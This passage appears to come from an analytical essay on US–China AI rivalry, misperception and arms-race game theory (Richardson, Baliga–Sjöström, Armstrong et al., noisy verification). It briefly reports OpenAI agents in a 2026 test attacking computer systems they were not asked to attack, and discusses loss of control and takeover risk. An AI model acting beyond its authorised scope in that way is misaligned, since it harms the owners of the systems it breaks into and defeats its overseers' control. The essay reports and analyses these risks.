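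A chip sale meant to keep the buyer dependent fits the containment reading nearly as well as a ban does, and an American cabinet member had stated that motive. The H200 decision also weakened Washington's original explanation, because if those chips were a serious military danger in Chinese hands, it would be odd to allow their sale in return for a share of the revenue. But Beijing's caution is not clear evidence of what it believed about American motives, because it also wants Chinese companies to buy chips from Huawei and would have had a reason to discourage imports even if it had trusted Washington.

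### American companies as arms of the state

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The next year it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. According to research by Xiao (2025), quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers regularly linked DeepMind's achievements to the power of the American state and saw the private firm's capabilities as an extension of the government's.

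This was a poor description of Google at the time. In 2018 the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of its employees objected. Chinese military researchers may have assumed that American companies relate to their government as Chinese companies do to theirs. They also had something to gain, since army researchers can use a foreign threat to argue for a bigger budget, as American contractors can.

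The Chinese reading has since become more accurate. Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each, and that the government could obtain strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent of it. They add that whether a foreign government is right about these links may hardly matter to the risk of war. If Chinese officials believe that an American laboratory's model in effect belongs to the Pentagon, they will respond to it as a military development.

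The Stargate project made the line between company and government still harder to see. Private firms were to pay for its data centers, but Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, on his first full day back in office, with the companies' leaders beside him. OpenAI said the project would provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies," and a Chinese analyst could reasonably have taken that literally. But the ceremony and the statement are weak evidence of state direction, because presidents like to take credit for private investment and companies like to call their products vital to the nation. Who paid for the sites and who could decide what ran on them would be better evidence of how far Washington controlled Stargate.

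Two months earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implied secrecy, military purpose and a weapon that the United States went on to use. The commission only advises Congress, so a foreign reader could easily give its report too much weight. But in November 2025 Trump ordered the government's laboratories to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission, and his order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

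In 2026 the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha) published *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (roughly, "'We can't let China catch up': America's AI giants grow ever more hawkish"). Drawing on reporting by The Guardian, the article traces the commission's proposal to Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay of a few months before, and places both alongside a statement by Palantir's chief executive that either America or China would dominate. It also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta treat the contest more as business, and that Nvidia's chief executive supports the use of Chinese models, so it does not describe a single American plan.

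Guancha is less fair about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposed system of mutual deterrence. The article presents it as a plan to freeze the technology near AGI and force other countries to hold back by threatening to destroy their facilities, and does not mention that American data centers would face the same threat. This makes the proposal look like another example of American aggression, even though it would let China stop an American bid for dominance.

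### A slowdown that looked like containment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, the American executive Amodei (2026) asked the whole AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. He did so because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack during a test that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

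Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According to *他存心置北京于死地* (阿波罗新闻网, 2026), a repost of a Radio France Internationale report, Amodei compared the talks he wanted with China to the Cold War's strategic arms limitation talks.

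In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to hold China back by stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on smuggling, distillation and the use of foreign data centers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures, done well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He also acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would not work without China's cooperation.

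Chinese state media answered within a day. In an editorial, the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, called the essay a "Cold War playbook." *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the editorial said the true agenda was to curb China's AI and protect an American monopoly. The editorial added that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026) reports that China Daily said Amodei meant to "blunt China's AI advance."

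China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post like White House policy. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and that all parties should work together (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

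Within days, Chinese state media had called the proposed slowdown a plan to contain China, and the White House had rejected it for the opposite reason. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump described the push as a conspiracy in Beijing's favor. Trump also said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI wins."

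### Was the Chinese reading fair?

Chinese commentators were right about what the package would do to China. Amodei had said openly that it would widen the American lead. Anthropic likewise argues, in a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. 阿波罗新闻网, an overseas outlet hostile to the Communist Party, read the package the same way, reposting the French report under a headline that means "He is out to destroy Beijing."

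Chinese observers had a weaker case for saying that safety was a pretext. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical response, sets out the argument that connects the two halves of Amodei's essay. In Amodei's view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects tied to the Communist Party, or those projects will overtake them. If American companies are 12 months ahead, they can work on safety for up to 12 months, and if chip controls widen the lead to 24 months, they can work on it for up to 24. Someone who sincerely feared AI and distrusted China would therefore ask for the controls, and so would someone who cared only about holding China back.

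To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a sincere executive would ask for tighter controls with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.95. An observer who began by giving the two explanations equal odds should then raise the probability of a pretext only from 0.50 to 0.54. If a sincere executive would also offer to admit evaluators with probability 0.6, and an insincere one with probability 0.2, the two pieces of evidence together lower the probability of a pretext to 0.28. Chinese coverage, however, dwelt on the controls and gave the evaluators little attention.

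*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an American critique, shares the Chinese suspicion of Amodei's motives. It notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. The three Chinese experts the Global Times interviewed also pointed to business motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains in value when people see it as "strategic infrastructure", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. This reading differs from the commerce ministry's, since an essay written to protect a company's profits would reveal little about what the American government wants.

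Trump's rejection made the ministry's reading harder to defend, since an American government ploy would normally have the president's support. But Washington had already been restricting chips for four years, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Amodei cited, also thought that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The Commerce Department can tighten export rules by itself, while a slowdown needs rival companies to agree and the government to help them do it. Once Trump had refused, Beijing could reasonably expect to face the controls without getting the slowdown, which would justify rejecting the package whatever Amodei's motives were.

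In an Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, questioned how the United States could seek China's help with safety while denying it compute. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she asked.

Reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because a rival made it, may also have played a part, since this proposal came from an American. Chinese commentators who treat Stargate as a bid for hegemony should find an American slowdown at least slightly reassuring. Counting both as hostile would be an error, because they are opposite observations. This episode can't show whether the commentators make that error, because the proposed slowdown came with new restrictions. An American proposal to slow down that left the chip rules alone would be a fairer test.

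### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese observers rejected Amodei's proposal, but some had much the same fears. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, had recently told state media that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement. A Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after the incident with OpenAI's agents. Both were addressing Chinese audiences, which makes it less likely that they were only performing for foreigners.

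On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of the intelligence service, published an essay on AI risks. He had probably finished it before he could have read Amodei's. He accused "hostile forces" of using AI-generated content to spread political rumors, and wrote that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. He promised better tools for assessing risks, more work on vulnerabilities and new guidelines on prevention. He also promised more international cooperation, particularly with poorer countries, but did not mention talks with the United States.

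The Economist concludes from such statements that Chinese officials see America as the main source of danger from AI. In Chen's account, the party's hold on public opinion is at risk, and an American company could threaten it just by selling a good text generator. Few American officials would consider that aggressive. Chen's essay is evidence of what one powerful ministry wants other officials to believe, so it deserves more weight than a tabloid editorial. But a security ministry gains money and authority when people feel threatened, so Chen had an interest in giving his warning, much as American contractors do in giving theirs.

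### Chinese scholars on the security dilemma

Some Chinese scholars describe the rivalry in almost the same terms as Jervis and Herz. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025) finds four elements from Herz in US–China AI competition: no authority or binding treaty governs AI, each side is unsure of the other's intentions, each takes steps to protect itself, and everyone ends up less safe. Xiao lists export controls, investment screening and the Entity List among the American steps, and says that China sees them as an effort to contain it and deny its legitimate right to develop. Xiao also acknowledges that Chinese industrial policy and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, made American officials more cautious.

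That acknowledgement is brief, and the essay presents China's programs as ordinary development and America's as acts of rivalry. A full account of a security dilemma would also explain why Chinese military spending, or the close ties between Chinese companies and the army, might frighten an American. The framing also suits Beijing, because if both countries are acting only out of fear, Washington should relax its controls, as the Chinese government has been asking it to do.

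In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, published the following March, Xiao Qian (2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse because its complexity and opacity make intentions hard to verify. According to Xiao, both governments know many of the risks, but each first asks whether a proposal to cooperate would help the other side. The reception of Amodei's essay six months later closely fits this description.

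The essay also proposes a cultural explanation. Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency gradually create trust, while Chinese diplomats more often think trust must come before cooperation. Chinese officials could therefore reject even a fair American offer of mutual inspections, because they would see it as a request to expose themselves to a country they do not yet trust. But China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined without trusting the other members. The reluctance could also have a cause other than culture, since a state that is behind has more to lose from showing how far behind it is.

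In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University doubts that the security dilemma fully explains the competition. Qi agrees that both armed forces fear falling behind and treat each other's deployments as pressure to do more, so that they could "win the race but lose security." But Qi argues that each also hopes to use AI to change the military balance in its own favor. If so, better understanding would remove only some of the competition, because each side would also see that the other does want an advantage.

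Xiao Qian's two essays and Qi's article all appeared in English, two of the three on a website about US–China relations, so they were partly meant to persuade foreigners. Qi's article is the more credible account of Chinese aims, because a scholar trying to reassure Americans would have little reason to say, as Qi does, that China is seeking military advantage as well.

### Where the two sides' misreadings differ

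Americans and Chinese make some of the same mistakes about each other. Chinese military researchers treated Google's laboratory as part of the American state, and American officials often assume that a Chinese company's plans are the government's. Many Americans suspect that Chinese plans for economic growth conceal a race to superintelligence, while Chinese commentators suspect that American talk of weapons and safety conceals an effort to contain China. Both sides can find alarming quotations to support their case, though this is easier for the Chinese because American executives and investors speak publicly so often.

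Chinese observers have firmer grounds for saying that Washington wants to keep China behind in AI than Americans have for describing China's ultimate aims. The United States has imposed export controls on China, and a senior American official said beforehand that the goal was the largest possible lead. The belief that the Chinese state is secretly racing to superintelligence depends on inferring a plan that no outsider has seen. But Chinese observers do not have firm grounds for saying that Washington wants to harm China for its own sake, because a frightened United States would also try to stay ahead.

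China's smaller share of compute makes mistakes more dangerous for it. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its missiles or lose them. A Chinese planner who wrongly trusts the United States could lose far more than an American planner who wrongly trusts China for a few months. A careful planner accepts many false alarms to avoid the more harmful mistake, so some Chinese suspicion that looks like bias may be caution.

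Being behind also gives China a reason, unrelated to misperception, to dislike restraint. If both countries stopped adding compute now, China would have between a seventh and a fifth of the American total. The Economist notes that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind. American officials who take a Chinese refusal to slow down as a sign of ambition may be overlooking that a frightened country in second place would also refuse.

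If Chinese suspicion comes mainly from weakness, it should ease as the gap closes. The government adviser's remark that Beijing may no longer need to demand chips in return for talks is slight evidence that this has begun. If Chinese officials still treated every American proposal as containment after their companies had caught up, a fixed image of the United States would be the likelier explanation.

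## How misreadings feed a race and break reciprocal promises

American and Chinese officials have each drawn conclusions about the other that go beyond the evidence. These mistakes do harm mainly when governments act on them. A government that overestimates its rival builds more data centers. The rival sees the data centers but not the mistake that led to them, so it has a sound reason to build more itself.

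### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write down the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his account of an arms race between two countries as a pair of them:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. For AI, x and y might stand for compute. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms. Richardson called a "fatigue", meaning how much a country's existing arms discourage it from buying more. He called g "grievance", a constant pressure to arm regardless of what the rival has. For the second country, l, b and h are the reaction, fatigue and grievance terms.

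If the two countries are identical, their arms levels stop changing at x = g/(a − k), where both rates are zero. With a = 1, g = 1 and k = 0.5, each country settles at 1/0.5 = 2 units.

If each country overestimates the other and reacts to m times its rival's true arms, the reaction coefficient becomes 0.5m and the resting level becomes 1/(1 − 0.5m).

| Each side's overestimate of the other | Level at which arms settle |
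|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 100% or more | No resting point |

An error of 20% adds a quarter to each arsenal, but raising the error from 60% to 80% doubles each arsenal. Each country's mistaken reaction produces real arms, which the other country then overestimates. Once the reaction is as strong as the restraint from fatigue, nothing in the model stops the growth.

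A misreading by one country is enough to make both arm more. If the first overestimates the second by 60% and the second sees accurately, they settle at 3 and 2.5 units. The error could easily be larger. If, as estimated, only 35% of announced American data centers have been completed, a Chinese planner who believed the announcements would overestimate the American buildout by a factor of almost three. With the same coefficients, China would settle at 8.5 units and a United States that saw China accurately would settle at 5.25. If American planners made an equally large error about China, the buildup would never level off.

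A mistake about motives may do less damage than a mistake about quantities. If suspicion raises both countries' grievance by 60%, arms settle at 3.2 units, compared with 5 under miscounting, because grievance does not grow with the rival's arsenal. But suspicion might also make a government react more sharply to each new site, which would raise k and have the same effect as miscounting.

The equations can also describe the deterrence model. Suppose the rival has a large grievance and a weak reaction, say h = 4 and l = 0.1, so that it builds mostly for reasons of its own. If the first country builds nothing, this rival settles at 4 units, only slightly below the 4.3 it would reach if the first country armed normally. The same restraint would halve a frightened rival's arms, from 2 units to 1.

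### What the equations leave out

Richardson described his equations as an account of "what people would do if they did not stop to think." The model leaves out choice, so no leader in it can notice a spiral and propose a way out, or decide to go to war. It also has no explicit budget. Smith adds that researchers disagree about what the model's symbols mean. For instance, they have taken a as the burden of existing arms, the speed at which a country moves toward a target, or bureaucratic inertia. With three countries, the group can be unstable even if every pair is stable.

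Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third country. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of this kind is limited. India and Pakistan appeared to fit the model better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

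Pressures inside each country are a rival explanation for the AI buildup. Google builds data centers partly because Microsoft does, so American compute could grow quickly even if China had none. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites Paul Scharre's argument that military AI spending is growing far too slowly to count as an arms race, and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. According to Hatz, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military applications.

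AI could also violate one of Richardson's assumptions. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argue that the model does not fit technologies with increasing returns, where each unit of effort yields more than the last. AI that helps to build better AI may be such a technology. A race of that kind can settle at several levels, and arms control might then move both countries from a high level to a low one.

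Richardson's arithmetic therefore shows how much overestimates would matter if the two countries react to each other, but we cannot learn from his equations how strongly they react.

### How a small chance of aggression spreads

Governments think before they act, and their reasoning can make matters worse. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two players who decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each player has a cost of building, c, which only that player knows and which can include political and moral costs as well as money. A player gains a small advantage, μ, if it builds and the rival does not, and suffers a large loss, d, if it holds back and the rival builds.

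| One player's payoff | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −c | μ − c |
| Holds back | −d | 0 |

A player whose cost is below μ represents a dominance-seeking state and builds no matter what the rival does. Every other player would most like both sides to hold back. But d is larger than any possible cost, so every player would rather build than be unarmed against an armed rival.

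Suppose building is worth 10 against a rival who builds (d) and 0.4 against one who doesn't (μ), and players' costs are evenly distributed between 0 and 8. The 5% of players with costs below 0.4 are then certain to build. Anyone facing a 5% chance of an armed rival finds building worthwhile if its cost is below 0.88, which is 5% of 10 plus 95% of 0.4. That raises the share who build to 11%. Every player can work this out, so each now fears an 11% chance of an armed rival instead of 5%. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, until everyone builds in the eighth round. This happens even though 95% of the players wanted no race and nobody misjudged how likely the other was to be aggressive.

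Jervis suggested that spirals happen partly because the people in them do not understand them, but the players in this game understand the spiral perfectly and still cannot escape it by reasoning alone.

Fear does not always make every player build. Let F(c) be the probability that a player's cost is below c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone builds, however small μ is, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. They call this requirement the multiplier condition, and it fails when few enough players have low costs. Suppose 5% of players always build, another 5% have costs between 0.4 and 3, and everyone else has a cost above 3. Even if the whole middle group built, players with costs above 3 would face only a 10% chance of an armed rival. Building would be worthwhile only at a cost below 1.36, so none of these players would build.

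A government can therefore start a race by misjudging how frightened its rival is, even if it is right about the rival's motives. An American president might correctly believe that China is very unlikely to seek dominance, but wrongly believe that Chinese leaders are nervous and would lose little by building. The president would expect them to build out of fear, and would build too. Baliga and Sjöström add that fear cannot spread in this way if both sides know one side's preferences for certain.

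Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can help, even though nothing enforces it. If aggressive players are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which talk cuts the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. Most players sound conciliatory and hold back if the other side does too. Players moderately inclined to arm sound hawkish, because a hawkish message leaves no doubt about what the rival will do next. The most aggressive players sound conciliatory to catch the rival unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström compare them with Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep his word. Peaceful players who trust conciliatory words will occasionally meet one of these aggressive players, and the risk is worth taking only because they are rare.

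All of this assumes that being left behind is worse than any cost of arming. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states aware of the dangers of superintelligence would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they thought others would. Fear could still spread in this situation, which is a stag hunt. But if some leaders came to think that building superintelligence was worse than letting a rival build it, they would hold back whatever they expected others to do, and fear would spread less easily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

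### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

In a race to build AI, a competitor can also speed up by taking less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. The teams also differ in enmity, which is 0 for a team that is equally happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

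Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The weaker one can win by cutting its safety far enough below the leader's, and it will be tempted to do so unless the leader has already cut its own. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the other team's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster.

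Misperception can make the leader much more reckless. If it thinks its lead is only 0.1, it cuts safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it judges its lead correctly but wrongly believes the rival's enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 60%. In both cases, it would have won safely if it had judged the rival correctly.

The formula lends some support to Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who have argued that a large American lead would leave time for safety work. But the leader has to want to use its lead that way. The formula also takes the lead as given, while trying to widen it could make the rival more hostile or prompt it to speed up.

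Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. For example, suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the two capabilities. That gap averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

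The average combines close and lopsided races, in which knowing the gap between rivals has opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are evenly matched cut more corners, while rivals who discover that one is far ahead have less reason to. Whenever the gap is larger than one half, which happens a quarter of the time, knowing about it makes the outcome safer. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied both effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

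Better intelligence could therefore calm the United States and China or make them more fearful, depending on what it revealed. An accurate count of chips should reassure American officials, since their country has five to seven times as much compute as China. But they could be alarmed to learn that an unreleased Chinese model was as good as the best American one.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards cutting corners. If the race is close, the model supports Brundage's view, because openness would show both sides how little safety work they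 could do without falling behind.

### Promises to hold back while the other side does

A government worried about a spiral could promise to hold back for as long as its rival does. No court has to enforce such a promise, because each side can answer a breach by resuming its own program. But each side has to judge whether the other has broken the promise, which is hard when outsiders can't easily tell training from other work.

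Suppose each side reviews the evidence every month, and a breach occurs in 5% of months. Monitoring detects 90% of breaches but also raises an alarm in 10% of months without a breach. Over 1,000 months, it would catch 45 of the 50 breaches and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 months. About two in three alarms would be false, even though many people would call the system 90% accurate.

The less often a rival cheats, the more likely it is that any given alarm is false. If breaches occurred in only 1% of months, 92% of alarms would be false. An official who thinks the rival cheats in 30% of months would expect only 21% of alarms to be false. Two officials can therefore agree about how accurate the monitoring is and still disagree about whether to retaliate.

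A false defection is conduct that complies with an agreement but that the other side mistakes for a breach. With these figures, a state that complied perfectly for a year would have a 72% chance of being accused at least once. If analysts waited for two independent signs before raising an alarm, the false-alarm rate would fall to 1%, and about one in five alarms would be false. But they would then miss 19% of real breaches instead of 10%. Better verification tools could lower the false-alarm rate without causing analysts to miss more breaches.

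### Retaliation and forgiveness under error

The simplest way to keep a conditional promise is tit-for-tat, which means holding back at first and then copying whatever the other side seemed to do last time. It can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if nobody makes mistakes. But Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) point out in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that a single error between two such players starts a long cycle of retaliation. One side punishes a breach that never happened, the other retaliates, and they keep alternating until another error interrupts them.

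With the monitoring described above, two honest governments playing tit-for-tat would both hold back in the first month. The probability that each holds back would fall to 66% by the sixth month and to 50% in the long run. Lower error rates would slow this decline, but the probability would still fall to 50% as long as false alarms and missed breaches were equally likely. If monitoring caught every breach but still produced false alarms, every retaliation would provoke another, and both governments would eventually race all the time.

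The table compares tit-for-tat with some more forgiving responses. It uses the same monitoring and the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. All figures are long-run averages.

| Response to an alarm | How often each of two honest states holds back | How often an honest state holds back against a constant racer | Payoff to each of two honest states | Payoff to the constant racer |
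|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retaliate | 50% | 10% | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| Ignore one alarm in three | 86% | 40% | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Ignore one alarm in two | 92% | 55% | 2.92 | 3.10 |
| Both race for two months, then resume | 72% | 35% | 2.72 | 2.71 |

A government that ignores one alarm in three is playing generous tit-for-tat. This greatly improves relations between honest governments, but it also gives a government that is secretly racing four times as many months of restraint from its rival. With these payoffs, a government does better by cheating once its rival ignores more than three alarms in eight. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, finds more generally that the most forgiving strategies do best under error, but that their forgiveness makes them easier to exploit.

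A contrite player accepts punishment without retaliating only if its own breach provoked it. After an accidental breach, it accepts one round of punishment, and cooperation then resumes. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) tested generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations. Generosity was very effective against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation faster with players that had, and without the risk of exploitation.

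But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice. If a company started a banned training run against its government's wishes, for example, that government would know it was at fault and could accept the punishment. After a false alarm, the accused government knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees the punishment as an unprovoked breach and retaliates. Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrition then fails just as tit-for-tat does. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list problems of control, imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. Contrition helps only with problems of control, which private companies make likely in AI. False alarms come from imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation.

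In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter described a remedy that works even when nobody knows who was at fault. They studied cartels whose members agree to limit production but can observe only the market price. A low price could mean that a member had cheated or that demand had fallen. In their model, a price below a set threshold starts a price war of fixed length, after which everyone returns to the agreement. If the scheme works, nobody cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The members know this but still have to fight the price wars, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped.

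George Downs and David Rocke applied this kind of reasoning to arms races in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). A state with poor intelligence can tolerate small apparent violations and punish larger ones for a limited time. In the table's example, two months is the shortest punishment that makes constant racing unprofitable. With punishments of that length, two honest governments spend more than a quarter of their time in punishments that neither deserved. Both governments also have to know when an alarm has gone off, just as all the members of a cartel can see the price. Otherwise, one will mistake the other's punishment for a new violation.

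The averages weight every month equally, which may be wrong for AI. If a few months of unopposed racing could bring a decisive strategic advantage, no government could accept holding back 40% of the time against a cheat, and people who fear concealed racing would have a good reason to oppose forgiveness. But two honest governments that shared this fear would forgive nothing, and false alarms alone would soon destroy their agreement.

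### What a spiral could lead to

The most likely result of a race is less careful development, because it requires no decision to harm anyone. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research, make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy that limits public debate. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful could determine the outcome for everyone.

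Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Wang had placed the "AI War" advertisement earlier that year.

Hendrycks and his two co-authors also proposed a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threatened sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to strikes on data centers. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

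Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable. Each state would have to see the other's projects clearly and be able to damage them, and each project's security would have to keep out terrorists but not a rival government. They think these conditions probably hold while the most advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but may not later, and they rate the risk of war as high. False alarms are also a problem, because a state that sabotages every apparent bid for dominance will sometimes attack an ordinary commercial project.

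Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that open attack could be rational. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country might strike first with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. They think a state can race without risking such an attack only if its adversaries do not understand what superintelligence means, if it can keep the project secret, or if its adversaries expect to win. They adopt the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage from people who favor racing, to show that racing is dangerous even if that assumption is right. Anyone who rejects it has much less reason to expect an attack.

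Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organization, are more doubtful than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states would attack. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash's 2025 working paper on preventive attack, say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's program.

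To order an attack, leaders would have to believe that the rival was close to a decisive advantage, that a strike would set it back long enough to matter, and that they could survive the response. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody could rehearse one in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys, randomize its movements or disconnect its systems from networks. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore provoke an attack even if Fearon is right.

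Burdette and Demelash have the stronger case on open attack for now, because such an attack would risk nuclear war to prevent something that may never happen. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if one side's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more convincing about covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny. But a government that expects covert sabotage may see it where there is none, such as when a training run fails for ordinary technical reasons. If the OpenAI agents that went astray in the summer of 2026 had broken into a Chinese laboratory, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's explanation.

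## Telling a frightened rival from an aggressive one

People who reject the spiral model's advice have a strong reply to the evidence on bias and false alarms. The rival may really want dominance, and a government can be right to act on that fear even when the fear is probably mistaken, just as homeowners insure against fires that most of them will never have. How sure a government should be before it trusts a rival depends on how much harm would come from trusting an aggressive rival and how much from treating a frightened one as aggressive.

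### How much certainty trust requires

Let *p* be the probability that the rival seeks dominance. Suppose a government that distrusts its rival races, and one that trusts it holds back. Distrusting a frightened rival costs L1, mostly the waste and danger of a race that neither side needed. Trusting an aggressive one costs L2, the harm from falling behind a state that will use its lead. Both count only the extra cost of being wrong, compared with having judged the rival correctly. The expected cost of distrust is then (1 − *p*) × L1 and the expected cost of trust is *p* × L2, so distrust is the better policy when

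*p* > L1/(L1 + L2)

If L2 is nine times L1, distrust is the better choice when the probability that the rival is aggressive exceeds 10%. The harsher version of the stag hunt had the same ratio, so to cooperate, a player had to be more than 90% sure that the other would too.

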